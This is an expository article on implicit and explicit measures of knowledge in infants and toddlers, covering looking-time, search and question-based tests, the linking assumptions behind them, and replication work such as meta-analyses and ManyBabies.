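# Implicit and explicit measures of understanding: how the response a test asks for changes its verdict

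## Four kinds of test, and what "implicit" and "explicit" mean

Researchers use implicit and explicit measures to find out what someone knows. An implicit measure records a response, such as how long an infant looks at an event, without asking for a judgement. An explicit measure asks for a judgement, usually as a spoken answer. The two often disagree. *False-belief understanding in infants* (Baillargeon, Scott and He, 2010) reports that most three-year-olds give the wrong answer when asked where a girl will look for a marble that another child moved in her absence. Yet 15-month-olds look longer when a person in the girl's position reaches for the object's real location, as though they expected her to reach for the wrong place. Researchers who study AI systems have the same choice of measure. They can read off the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence, or they can ask the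 model whether the sentence is grammatical.

In each of these cases, the researcher observes only a response and infers from it what the participant knows. The reasoning behind that inference depends on the kind of response.

### One hidden toy, four tests

Suppose an experimenter shows a two-year-old a toy duck, puts it in the left of two boxes and closes both lids. Does the child know where the duck is?

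In a violation-of-expectation test, the experimenter can open the left-hand box and time how long the child looks. On some trials the duck is there, and on others it has been removed through a hatch she cannot see, so the outcome looks impossible. If children look longer at the empty box than at the one with the duck, the researcher infers that they expected a duck. The child doesn't have to understand words or plan a hand movement, but she does have to watch the hiding, remember the location until the lid opens, notice the mismatch and find it worth looking at. More complicated scenes require more memory. *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information* suggests that success in one such test may have depended on working memory (the capacity to hold and revise information over a short time), because the infants had to store what a person believed and update it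 from trial to trial. The test also assumes that a longer look means surprise, which *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* treats as an interpretation of looking time.

The experimenter can also push the boxes forward and let the child look for the duck herself. In this search test, she must want the duck, remember where it went, choose a box, and plan and carry out a reach. If she has just found the duck several times in the right-hand box, she may also have to stop herself from reaching there out of habit when it is hidden elsewhere. Psychologists call the ability to suppress such a ready response inhibitory control. *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* uses a search test of this design to measure inhibitory control and working memory, which shows that a correct search takes much more than knowing the location.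 A search test falls between implicit and explicit measures because nobody asks the child for a judgement, but she has to act on what she knows.

An anticipatory-looking test records where the child looks before the duck comes back. The experimenter might light up both lids a moment before the duck pops out, and an eye tracker records which box the child looks at in that interval. She must have learned from earlier trials that the duck appears after the light, and she must predict where in time, since a correct look after the duck appears doesn't count. In an experiment by Southgate, Senju and Csibra that Baillargeon and her co-authors describe, 25-month-olds first watched a woman reach through one of two small doors for a toy after both doors had lit up. Then, in the test trial, the lights went on and the experimenters recorded which door the children looked at.

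The last way is to ask her, "Where is the duck?" She must understand the words, work out what the adult wants, choose an answer and give it by speaking or pointing. This demands little when the question is about a duck in a box, but much more when it is about someone else's mistake. In the marble story, a girl called Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, Ann moves it to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look. According to *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding*, the question makes the child start selecting a response, which often triggers a bias towards the marble's real location, and she must inhibit that bias before she can answer that Sally will look in the basket. *False belief understanding in deaf children* reports that children with better vocabulary, grammar and conversational skill tend to do better on spoken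 stories of this type.

Psychologists call anything that a test requires beyond the knowledge in question a task demand. The demands of the four tests do not always increase in the order above, from looking to answering. Scott and Baillargeon (2017), in *Early False-Belief Understanding*, describe a task in which an adult hides two toys in two boxes and leaves, and an experimenter swaps them. The adult returns, points to one box and asks the child to fetch the toy in it. A child who allows for the adult's mistake should go to the other box, and most 17-month-olds in the original experiment did. *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task* reports a failure to reproduce this result. Children between three and four and a half did worse on the fetching task than on ordinary spoken questions, plausibly because they had to follow a pointing finger and then suppress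 the urge to go where it pointed.

### Spontaneous and elicited responses

Developmental psychologists often use slightly different terms for this distinction. Baillargeon, Scott and He call a child's response elicited when she answers a direct question, and spontaneous when she produces it unprompted while watching a scene. Violation-of-expectation and anticipatory-looking tests both record spontaneous responses. Scott and Baillargeon later divided elicited-response tasks into two kinds. In elicited-prediction tasks, the child says what a mistaken person will do. In elicited-intervention tasks, the experimenter prompts her to do something for that person, such as fetching a toy. Elicited-intervention tasks, like search tests, fall between implicit and explicit.

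A response is elicited if the child was prompted to give it and spontaneous if not, largely regardless of which part of the body moves. Pointing is elicited when a four-year-old points to the basket to answer a question, but spontaneous when an 18-month-old points, unasked, to let an adult know that her toy has moved.

Implicit tests can also use language. In *False-belief understanding in 2.5-year-olds* (2012), Scott, He and colleagues read toddlers a picture-book version of the marble story in which Emily hides an apple and Sarah moves it while Emily naps. At the end, the children heard "Emily is looking for her apple" and saw two pictures, one of Emily searching where she had left the apple and one of her searching where it now was. Over six seconds, they looked at the first picture for an average of 3.6 seconds and at the second for 1.8. In a version where Emily watched Sarah move the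 apple, the preference reversed. The story demanded about as much language as the standard spoken test, which children of this age fail. The difference was that nobody asked them a question. Each condition had only 14 children, although another group of 14 repeated the main result. Earlier experiments that recorded anticipatory looks during spoken stories had given mixed results with children under three, so the finding is less secure than the reversal suggests.

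### Three senses of "implicit"

Researchers use the word "implicit" in at least three senses. An implicit measure is a test in which subjects are not asked for a judgement. Implicit knowledge is knowledge that the subject cannot report. An implicit process is an automatic one, which runs without intention, is hard to control and takes little effort. Klein and Sherman (2023), in *Measuring and Modeling Implicit Cognition*, complain that it is unclear which of these features people have in mind when they say "implicit measure".

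Much of the confusion comes from research on social attitudes, where the term "implicit" has two origins. Gawronski (2019) traces one to work on evaluations that come to mind automatically, and the other to work on memory, where past experience can influence a response even though the person does not remember it. Corneille and Hütter (2020), in *Implicit?*, reviewed two decades of this literature and found that researchers switch between senses of the word, sometimes within the same article. In a 2017 article that the review quotes, Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, who helped to establish the term, equate "implicit" with "indirect" and state that indirect does not mean unconscious and direct does not mean conscious. They also admit that they sometimes use the term more loosely. Corneille and Hütter would drop the word from attitude research. That may be the right advice for their field,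 but using "implicit" to mean "indirect" is harmless as long as it only describes the procedure, since anyone can check from the method whether the test asked for a judgement.

The hidden duck shows how the senses come apart. Let an adult watch the duck go into the left-hand box, and then open the box to show it empty. She stares. The stare is an implicit measure of her expectation, and yet nothing about the expectation is beyond report: ask her what is wrong and she will say that the duck was in there a moment ago. Now take a child who was looking out of the window during the hiding, and ask her which box the duck is in. She picks one, and half the time she is right. Her answer is an explicit measure, and there is no knowledge behind it, reportable or otherwise. Repetition helps, because the chance of guessing correctly on every one of *n* independent trials is (1/2)ⁿ, or about 6% for four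 trials. (If the duck always goes to the left and she always says "left", repetition does not help at all.)

An explicit measure can also pick up an influence that the person is unaware of. Corneille and Hütter's example is the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them. Psychologists often cite it as a prime case of implicit cognition, but they usually demonstrate it by asking people how much they like something.

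The third sense does not match the first any better. If spontaneous looks came from a purely automatic process, extra mental work should not affect them, but *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* reports that it does. The evidence on inhibitory control is mixed. The study of 18-month-olds' searches found no relation between their errors and their anticipatory looks in a false-belief test, but it cites an earlier experiment in which infants' performance on a task of reaching around an obstacle was related to their looking times.

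### From a response to a claim about knowledge

Whichever test a researcher chooses, a claim that the subject passed and therefore knows something has the same form:

1. The subject gave response R.
2. Subjects give R only if they know K.
3. So the subject knows K.

The argument is valid, and the first premise is usually a matter of record. Nearly every dispute concerns the second, which is the linking assumption: the premise that connects a recorded response to the knowledge it supposedly reveals. A claim that the subject failed and therefore lacks the knowledge needs a different one:

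1. The subject did not give response R.
2. Subjects who know K give R.
3. So the subject does not know K.

Inferring understanding from a pass requires the premise that subjects pass only if they understand, while inferring a lack of understanding from a fail requires the premise that subjects pass if they understand. Neither premise follows from the other, so a test can support strong conclusions from a pass and almost none from a fail, or the reverse.

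| Test | A pass shows knowledge only if | A fail shows ignorance only if |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of expectation | nothing else about the empty box attracts longer looks | a child who remembers the duck reliably looks longer when it is missing |
| Search | luck or habit did not take her hand to the left | a child who knows would want the duck and could manage the reach |
| Anticipatory looking | her eyes had no other reason to go left | a child who knows would predict in time and look where she predicts |
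| Direct question | she did not guess | a child who knows would understand the question and be able to answer |

In practice both premises hold only more or less, and probability expresses this better than "if" and "only if". By Bayes' rule, the probability that a subject knows K, given that she passed, is

P(K | R) = P(R | K) P(K) / [P(R | K) P(K) + P(R | not K) P(not K)].

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance a child knows where the duck is. When asked to choose the correct box, children who know succeed 90% of the time and children who don't know succeed 50% of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability that the child knows to 64%, while a wrong one lowers it to 17%. Now suppose the experimenter instead asks the child to tell the whole story of where the duck went, and 40% of the children who know can do it, compared with 2% of those who don't. A pass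 raises the probability to 95%, while a fail lowers it to 38%. Making the test more demanding has made passing, rather than failing, the more informative result.

The picture-book study protected both premises in a single design. One worry was that toddlers might look at the correct picture simply because they connected Emily with the container she had handled, without any idea of what she believed. The version in which Emily watched the apple move addresses this, because that association alone would have led them to look at the same picture in both versions. The other worry was that toddlers might fail because they could not follow the story. On the earlier pages, 27 of the 28 children looked longer at the picture that matched the line they were hearing, so poor comprehension of the story would have been an unlikely explanation for failure on the last pages.

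The idea that people may know more than a test shows owes much to linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, free of memory limits, distractions, lapses of attention and slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and the linguist has to work out from it the system of rules that the speaker has mastered. Chomsky did not think linguists could settle this by asking the speaker, because a grammar specifies "what the speaker actually knows, not what he may report about his knowledge", and speakers can be wrong about what they know. He allowed that their statements may still be useful evidence. On this view, a spoken judgement is also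 a kind of performance, and is not inherently better evidence of what someone knows than where they look or reach.

Psychologists have since broadened "competence" to mean what a subject knows or can do in principle, and "performance" to mean what she does on a given test. A well-known weakness of this broader usage is that a researcher who believes subjects have a competence can blame every failure on performance. That explanation is useful only when it leads to a prediction, for instance that children will pass at a younger age once the experimenter removes a specific demand from the test.

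Psychologists speak of a dissociation when a subject passes one test and fails another that was supposed to measure the same knowledge. In a double dissociation, a second subject shows the opposite pattern, and researchers sometimes take this as proof that two separate mechanisms are at work. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, challenges that inference with a simple case in which the mechanisms behind two tasks overlap almost completely. Similarly, suppose two children remember that the duck is in the box. One has her arm in a sling, so she can say where the duck is but cannot reach for it. The other does not speak the experimenter's language, so he can reach for the duck but cannot answer. Searching and answering dissociate in both directions, even though the children have the same memory.

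A dissociation can therefore be explained in four main ways. The subject may have the knowledge but be unable to meet a task demand of the test she failed. Her representation of the fact may be graded, strong enough to guide one response but too weak to guide the other. The two tests may draw on separate kinds of knowledge, only one of which she has. Or the gap may be a measurement artifact, produced by noise, scoring or an unreliable result.

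## Looking time: what a longer look shows

One of the best-known violation-of-expectation tests grew out of a disagreement with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget had noticed that infants under about nine months will not lift a cloth to reach a toy they have just seen disappear under it, though they can grasp both cloth and toy. He concluded that, for them, a toy out of sight no longer exists. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, doubted this. To search, an infant has to move the cloth in order to grasp the toy, and infants only start to combine actions in this way at about nine months. Younger infants might therefore fail to search even if they believe the toy still exists. So the researchers designed a test in which the infant only has to watch.

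### The rotating screen

Each infant, about five months old, sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden screen hinged along its base lay flat on the stage floor, then swung through 180 degrees like a drawbridge until it lay flat on the far side. Then it swung back. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds in a row, or after two minutes, and the next began three seconds later. As the movement became familiar, the infants looked for less time, which psychologists call habituation. The experimenters repeated the trials until the infant's looking time over three consecutive trials was at most half that over the first three. This took seven or eight trials on average.

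Next, the experimenters placed a yellow box behind the screen, showed it to the infant, and alternated two test events. In both, the rising screen hid the box. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box, and swung back. In the impossible event, it rotated the full 180 degrees as though the box were not there, then swung back to reveal the box in its original place. The experimenters used a one-way mirror to create this effect. When the screen reached the box, they switched the lights so that the infant saw the reflection of an identical stage without a box. Two observers watched the infant through peepholes and pressed a button whenever she looked at the stage. They could not see the events and did not know their order.

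The impossible event repeats the movement that has just bored the infant, while the possible event has a new, shorter one. An infant who forgets the box as soon as it disappears should therefore look longer at the possible event. The 21 infants instead looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of test trials (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004). For another 22 infants, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path, so neither movement was impossible. This group had no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree movement first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

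In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the experiment with younger infants and a better control. The control infants saw the same movements without a box, because infants who look equally at two events with a box at the side might be staring at the box. A hidden platform now lowered the box out of the screen's way. The table gives the average looking time per test trial.

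| Infants (average age) | Behind the screen | Screen turns 180° | Screen stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (4 months 14 days) | box | 29.2 s | 17.7 s |
| 12 (4 months 14 days) | nothing | 15.1 s | 16.2 s |
| 9 fast habituators (3 months 24 days) | box | 23.8 s | 14.7 s |
| 11 slow habituators (3 months 24 days) | box | 23.5 s | 27.7 s |
| 7 fast habituators (3 months 24 days) | nothing | 17.1 s | 19.8 s |
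| 12 slow habituators (3 months 24 days) | nothing | 20.3 s | 18.3 s |
| 12 fast habituators (3 months 15 days) | toy | 22.0 s | 14.2 s |
| 12 slow habituators (3 months 15 days) | toy | 23.2 s | 26.4 s |

The result is clear at four and a half months, although individual looks varied a great deal (the standard deviation for the impossible event was 20.6 seconds). It is much less clear at three and a half months. Neither of the younger groups showed a preference overall. Baillargeon found one only when, after looking at the data, she separated the infants who had habituated within six or seven trials from those who took longer or never reached the criterion. She then tested 24 more infants, with a Mr. Potato Head in place of the box, and found the same split. But the slow habituators were also fussier during the test trials, so it is hard to tell whether they lacked the expectation or were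 just tired.

Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992), in *Origins of knowledge*, applied the same logic to falling objects. In one experiment, four-month-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen, then saw it on the stage floor when the experimenter removed the screen. The experimenter then put a shelf in the ball's path, replaced the screen and dropped the ball again. This time the infants saw the ball either on the shelf or on the floor beneath it, which it could have reached only by passing through the shelf. As before, infants looked longer at the impossible outcome, even though it looked more familiar.

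The infants' looking times in the same series were consistent with continuity (objects move on unbroken paths) and solidity (they do not pass through each other), but not with gravity or inertia. Spelke (1994) reports a similar division in *Early knowledge of object motion*, where infants of four and six months expected continuity but not inertia. Evidently infants do not look longer at everything an adult would find odd, and the method does not always give researchers the result they hope for.

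### From a longer look to a hidden box

To get from these looking times to the claim that infants know the box is still there, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The infants can tell the two test events apart.
2. They do not look longer at one of them because of how new or familiar it looks.
3. They look longer because it breaks an expectation.
4. They would not have that expectation unless they represented the hidden box.

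Critics have disputed each of these claims. They question whether the infants discriminate the events at all, because the groups are small and looking times vary, so the difference could be due to chance. The order of events also affected looking. In Baillargeon's first experiment, infants who saw the 180-degree movement first looked longer at it than at the shorter movement (24.2 seconds against 14.5), while those who saw the shorter movement first looked about equally at both. She averaged these figures over the box and no-box groups, so they do not explain the difference between the groups, but they show that something other than the box can easily affect looking.

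The objection about novelty has caused more trouble. Infants tend to prefer a new display once they have taken in the old one, but an infant who is still taking it in may prefer the familiar one. The rotating-screen test makes the impossible event the familiar one. This guards against a preference for novelty, but a preference for familiarity could still explain longer looks at the impossible event. *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) tested this with a design that Bogartz, Shinskey and Speaker had introduced in 1997. The study habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a screen turning 180 degrees with no block, a screen turning 120 degrees up to a block, or a screen turning 180 degrees and apparently passing through a block. Every infant then saw all three events and a 120-degree turn with no block. If infants look longer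 at an event because it is impossible, they should look longer at the screen passing through the block regardless of what they saw in habituation. The paper concluded that the infants' looking depended on novelty and familiarity instead. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen came to a similar view in 2000 after testing eight-month-olds.

Baillargeon's control condition counts against the familiarity account. Infants in it habituated to the same 180-degree movement, so if they preferred what was familiar, they should also have looked longer at that movement in the test, and they did not. A critic could reply that the box gave the other group more to take in, which returned them to preferring the familiar movement. The data offer some support for this, since the infants who saw the box looked longer overall. But then the slow habituators, who had made the least progress in taking in the display, should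 have preferred the familiar movement most, and they looked slightly longer at the new one. Baillargeon also suggested in a footnote that infants might react the same way without habituation trials. Later experiments with other hidden-object events found that young infants do, and without those trials they have no familiar event to prefer. The familiarity account may well be right about the experiment by Bogartz and colleagues, but to explain the 1987 results it needs the extra assumption about the box, which the slow habituators' results contradict.

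Baillargeon and colleagues wrote that the infants were "surprised, or puzzled", and looking time does not show which. *Amazed or Amused* (2026) adds amusement as a possibility, since earlier research found that infants smile and laugh when people do unusual but possible things. For a claim about knowledge, it matters little which of these the infant feels, provided that she is reacting to a mismatch with what she expected. Impossible events also bring changes in facial expression, pupil size and blood flow in the brain, which makes it unlikely that the longer looks are unrelated to the mismatch.

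It is harder to tell where the expectation comes from. Baillargeon mentions that the habituation trials may have taught the infants that this screen turns freely through empty space and stops at a hard surface. Infants who learned this during the trials would still have to remember the box, but they would not have arrived with any general principle about solid objects.

Paulus (2022) argues that researchers should stop using the violation-of-expectation method, on the grounds that a research method is itself a hypothesis that can turn out to be wrong. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) reply in a commentary that researchers have used the method in thousands of studies and that it has strong construct validity, meaning that it measures what they intend it to measure. *The violation-of-expectation paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) surveys more than 35 years of research with the method,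 covering infants' expectations about objects, numbers, language, moral behavior and other people's minds. It also answers the standard criticisms of "rich" interpretation, the practice of crediting infants with concepts because of how long they look at events. This range of results is a good answer to any objection that depends on the details of one display. For example, a preference for 180-degree rotations cannot explain why infants look longer at an impossible sum. But the range of results doesn't rule out a flaw that all the experiments share, and checking for one requires data from many experiments at once.

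Perceptual accounts offer alternatives to the last premise, that the expectation depends on a represented hidden object. Marshall Haith argued in 1998 that a lingering sensory trace of the object might explain what others attributed to reasoning. Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2015), in *Perception of Object Persistence*, propose that infants perceive objects as persisting, rather than reasoning about events from innate core knowledge, as the dominant view holds.

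The best evidence that infants have more than a sensory trace of a hidden object is that they use its properties. *Young infants' reasoning about the physical and spatial properties* reports that seven-month-olds took account of the height of the object behind the screen, and of whether it would squash, in judging where the screen should stop. In *Object individuation in young infants*, Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) say this kind of test examines whether infants realize that a hidden object continues to exist, keeps its features and location, and still obeys the regularities that visible objects obey. A fading image of a box might be enough for the first of these, but it is hard to see how an infant could use it to work out that a soft object will give way. Five-month-olds have also succeeded after a delay of three or four minutes, which is a long time for a sensory trace to last.

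None of this refutes Bremner, Slater and Johnson's account. If perception itself keeps track of an object's height and softness while the object is out of sight, then the infant represents the hidden object on their account too. They disagree with Spelke and Baillargeon about whether the infant reasons from principles and whether those principles are innate, but longer looks at the impossible event fit either view.

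Equal looking at the two events is harder to interpret. An infant may have forgotten the box, or she may not expect solid things to block each other. She may also remember the box and expect solid things to block each other, but be too restless to show it. The slow habituators' equal looking is therefore not evidence enough to conclude that they had forgotten the box.

### Two kinds of novelty in 76 studies

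No single experiment can settle whether longer looks at impossible events are just another response to visual change. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) addressed this question with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. After screening 2,798 records, they pooled 76 studies from 33 papers, five of them unpublished, with 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. The studies tested expectations about objects (for example, that they fall when unsupported) or agents (for example, that they take an efficient path to a goal). For 60 of the studies, they also had data on each of the 1,482 infants.

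The separation of the two kinds of novelty rests on three consecutive trials. An infant sees the last habituation event, then the two test events, one expected and one unexpected, with half the infants seeing them in each order. The expected event looks new but breaks no expectation. So Kunin and her co-authors defined

perceptual novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last habituation event

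violation-of-expectation effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event.

They included only studies in which the unexpected event looked no newer than the expected one. If infants cared only about visual change, the second difference should be zero or negative, unless the two events differed in some other way that drew their attention.

In the meta-analysis, the two effects were about the same size. Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at the visually new event than at the last habituation event, and 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one. Divided by the spread of looking times, these differences are 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.11 to 0.37 and 0.21 to 0.37. An effect of 0.29 is small. If looking times followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen look at an unexpected event would be longer than one at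 an expected event about 58% of the time. Ratios fitted the data better than differences, and on that scale infants looked about 1.25 times as long at the unexpected event. The ratio in Baillargeon's first experiment was 1.65, though she averaged over four pairs of trials and the meta-analysis used only the first. Early studies with a dozen infants per group often find larger effects than later work does.

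Two effects of equal size could have a single cause, so Kunin and colleagues examined what made each one larger or smaller. The perceptual novelty effect was larger in studies that habituated infants than in studies that showed everyone a fixed number of trials, but the violation-of-expectation effect did not depend on this. The violation-of-expectation effect was smaller in studies of older infants, while age made no clear difference to the perceptual novelty effect.

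The data on individual infants are more persuasive, because studies that differ in procedure tend to differ in much else. Among 499 infants in habituation studies, those who habituated in fewer trials responded more strongly to visual novelty, but no more strongly to the unexpected event. Among 603 infants in studies with a fixed number of trials, those whose looking had dropped by half showed the same pattern when compared with those whose looking had not.

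This counts against a general familiarity account. If infants look longer at impossible events because they have not finished with the familiar display, the size of the effect should depend on how far they had habituated, and it did not. Nor was the effect any larger in studies where the expected event looked newer than the unexpected one, even though a preference for the familiar should have had the most influence there. Among her youngest infants, Baillargeon found the effect only in fast habituators, but in the pooled data the speed of habituation does not predict it. The difference she found may reflect something particular to three-month-olds and rotating screens, or it may be chance. The case for knowledge of hidden objects at four and a half months does not depend on that difference.

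Studies with weak or negative results may be missing from the pool, and tests for this gave conflicting results. In one test, less precise studies had larger violation-of-expectation effects, which is a typical sign of missing results, but another test showed no bias. Correcting for missing studies lowered the effect to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method, both still reliably above zero. Kunin and her co-authors also left out many papers that did not report all the values they needed, including some in which infants looked longer at the expected or familiar event. The link with age is hard to interpret because researchers may design simpler displays for younger infants.

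The pooled studies also provide limited evidence about the rotating screen. All of the published papers date from 2005 or later, so the classic experiments are not among them, and many of the studies concern agents' goals and involve no hidden object. The meta-analysis supports the view that infants respond to something in unexpected events besides visual newness, which removes one general rival explanation. Evidence that they represent a hidden box must still come from the experiments with hidden boxes and their controls.

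### What larger samples have changed

Meta-analysts have to work with whatever studies other people chose to run. Since 2015, a consortium called ManyBabies has instead had many laboratories run one agreed experiment. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, June 2026) reviews the consortium's first decade, covering robustness, reliability and validity.

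Robustness varies widely from one finding to the next. In the first project, 67 laboratories confirmed that infants prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults use with babies. The next three projects produced null results or results opposite to the prediction. One of them tested rule learning, which has a research history similar to that of the violation-of-expectation test. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds nonsense syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti", and then new syllables that kept or broke the pattern. Fifteen of the 16 infants in the first experiment listened longer when the pattern was broken, an effect of 1.13 standard deviations. A later meta-analysis of 91 studies found an average effect of 0.25. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, then ran the test in 30 laboratories, with a plan fixed in advance. They found no effect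 across the 650 infants in the main analysis, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that there was none.

The published average of 0.25 for rule learning therefore did not guarantee that the effect would replicate, and the violation-of-expectation average of 0.29 is not much higher. There is more reason to trust the second average, because 62 of the 76 violation-of-expectation studies found an effect in the predicted direction, whereas rule-learning studies ranged from large preferences for novelty to large preferences for familiarity. But none of the first four ManyBabies projects tested whether infants expect hidden objects to persist. A large test of that expectation, with the analysis fixed beforehand, would be more useful than another meta-analysis.

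McMillan and colleagues concede much of what critics have said about validity. A longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and infant tests rarely let researchers tell which. They describe the shift from preferring the familiar to preferring the new as well documented but poorly understood, and a fifth project is now studying it directly. Bogartz and his co-authors based their objection on this shift, so a better account of it would show when the objection applies. The consortium is also combining looking time with pupil size and brain measures, reasoning that agreement among the measures would strengthen the interpretation.

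Larger samples do not make an individual infant's looking-time score more reliable. An infant who shows a strong preference on one occasion may not show it on the next. One ManyBabies spin-off found no link between infants' preference for baby-directed speech and their later vocabulary, but the preference scores were so unreliable that the result is hard to interpret. Looking times can show that a group of five-month-olds expects the screen to stop, but they are a poor basis for saying which of those infants expect it. This makes it hard to tell whether the same infant passes a looking test and fails a search test.

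## Search: why toddlers search for a hidden object in the wrong place

Piaget reached his conclusions about hidden objects by watching what infants do with their hands. Price (2009), in *Visuospatial Reasoning in Toddlers*, summarizes the order in which Piaget thought search develops. Between about four and eight months, infants reach for a familiar toy that is partly covered, but not for one that is completely covered. From about eight months, they lift the cover and take the toy. They can't find a toy that someone has moved while it was out of sight, for instance inside a closed hand, until they are between 18 and 24 months old.

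Infants who have just learned to lift a cover to find a hidden toy make a mistake called the A-not-B error. An experimenter hides a toy at one place, A, and the infant finds it there several times. The experimenter then hides it at a second place, B, while the infant watches, but the infant searches at A again. Most infants outgrow this error at around 12 months. Piaget thought that an infant who makes it does not yet separate the toy from her own actions. In his view, she has learned that searching at A makes something interesting happen, so she does it again.

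Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, review findings that this account doesn't easily explain. Ten-month-olds make the error more often after a five-second delay than with no delay, although waiting should not change what they understand about objects. Infants also make it when the toy at B is uncovered and in full view, so forgetting where it is can't be the whole explanation either. Arterberry, Hespos and Herth (2017), in *Integration of Thought and Action*, describe an experiment by Clearfield and colleagues in which five-month-olds retrieved objects correctly at both A and B, while infants of seven and eight months made the error. The younger infants' reaches varied more in speed and direction than the older infants' did. It seems unlikely that infants lose the concept of an object between five and seven months, and more likely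 that practice at reaching forms habits that lead to the error.

### Eyes and hands in the A-not-B test

If infants know that the toy is at B but cannot stop themselves reaching to A, they might still look at B. Adele Diamond noticed that infants often looked at B just before reaching to A, though Dunn and Bremner call her observation anecdotal. Hofstadter and Reznick provided firmer evidence. Infants who had to reach made errors, while infants who watched an experimenter retrieve the toy looked to the correct place. But Smith, Thelen and colleagues found that infants mostly looked where they reached, and Bell and Adams found that eight-month-olds did about equally well whether they had to look or reach. Bell and Adams's result is hard to interpret, because their infants succeeded on only about 55% of the trials in which the hiding place had not changed, compared with the usual 80 to 90%.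 Their procedure, which switched the toy back and forth, may have been too difficult for either response. So infants sometimes look at the right place while reaching to the wrong one, but it is not clear how often.

Dunn and Bremner measured another response, how often infants looked up at the experimenter after searching. They gave 48 nine-month-olds five trials at A and then hid the toy at B, with a five-second delay before each search. During the B trials, the experimenter looked straight ahead for 16 infants, towards B for another 16, and towards A for the rest.

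| Experimenter looks | Correct on first B trial | Average errors on B trials | Looks to experimenter after a wrong reach | Looks after a correct reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight ahead | 3 of 16 | 2.75 | 1.45 | 0 |
| towards B | 6 of 16 | 1.31 | 0.76 | 0 |
| towards A | 4 of 16 | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.77 |

Dunn and Bremner conclude that infants expect to find the toy where they reach, since they look up when it is not there. If so, a wrong reach reflects what the infant expects, rather than a failure to act on what she knows. But the infants looked up after reaching, when they could already see that the well was empty. An infant who had reached to A out of habit might look up for help too, whatever she had expected. Infants who reached correctly also had a toy to look at, which could explain why they looked up less. Dunn and Bremner answer that infants in the last group looked up even after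 finding the toy, but in that group an adult was staring at the wrong well, which gave the infants a good reason to look at her.

The effect of the experimenter's gaze is easier to accept. When she looked towards B, infants made about half as many errors, although most still went to A first. In an earlier experiment by Topál and colleagues, 81% of infants erred when the experimenter smiled and talked to them, and 48% when she sat sideways without communicating. Infants choosing at random would also be wrong about half the time, so those in the second condition may just have been distracted. If an adult's behavior can change where infants search, the A-not-B error is a poor measure of what they know about objects.

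### A falling ball and two cups

Two-year-olds have outgrown the A-not-B error and can solve the hardest of Piaget's search tests, so they should be able to search by hand using the knowledge that infants seem to show when they look. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) tested this in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events* by turning the infant shelf experiment into a search test.

In the first experiment, 30 two-year-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen three times, and each time saw it on the stage floor when the screen was removed. The experimenter then added a shelf, put one cup on it and another directly below, put the screen back and dropped the ball again. She or he then removed the screen and let the child fetch the ball. The shelf must have stopped the ball, so it had to be in the upper cup, but only 12 children (40%) reached for that cup first.

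They might have chosen the lower cup because it was easier to grab. To check, the experimenter showed 30 other children a ball in one of the cups and put both cups behind the screen, without dropping anything. These children could only guess, and 25 of them (83%) chose the upper cup, probably because they did not have to reach under the shelf. Most children in the main condition had therefore gone against a strong preference in order to give the wrong answer. (The paper reports a chi-squared of 24.8 for this comparison. Its own counts give about 11.9, which is still significant at p < 0.001.)

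The children might also have believed that falling things always end up at the bottom. Hood had found in 1995 that two-year-olds who watched a ball drop into a bent, opaque tube searched straight below where it went in. To test this, a third group of 30 children had the shelf in place from the start and saw the ball land on it three times before the test. 80% chose the upper cup, so the children had no fixed belief that the ball must be at the bottom. This doesn't show that they understood what a shelf does, because they had already seen the ball land in the upper cup, and children preferred that cup anyway.

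Of 15 children aged about two and a half, 14 passed the main test. Hood and colleagues did not run the baseline or control conditions at that age, so a preference for the upper cup may have helped these children. But the younger children presumably had the same preference, and they still failed.

The second experiment removed two possible difficulties. It used two curtained windows instead of cups, and the ends of the shelf stayed visible while a beanbag frog fell. Fifteen children first saw the frog land on the floor. After the experimenter inserted the shelf, only three of them searched above it. Another 12 first saw the frog land on the shelf. After the experimenter took the shelf away, all 12 searched at the upper window, although nothing there could hold the frog up. In total, 24 of the 27 children searched where they had seen the frog land before.

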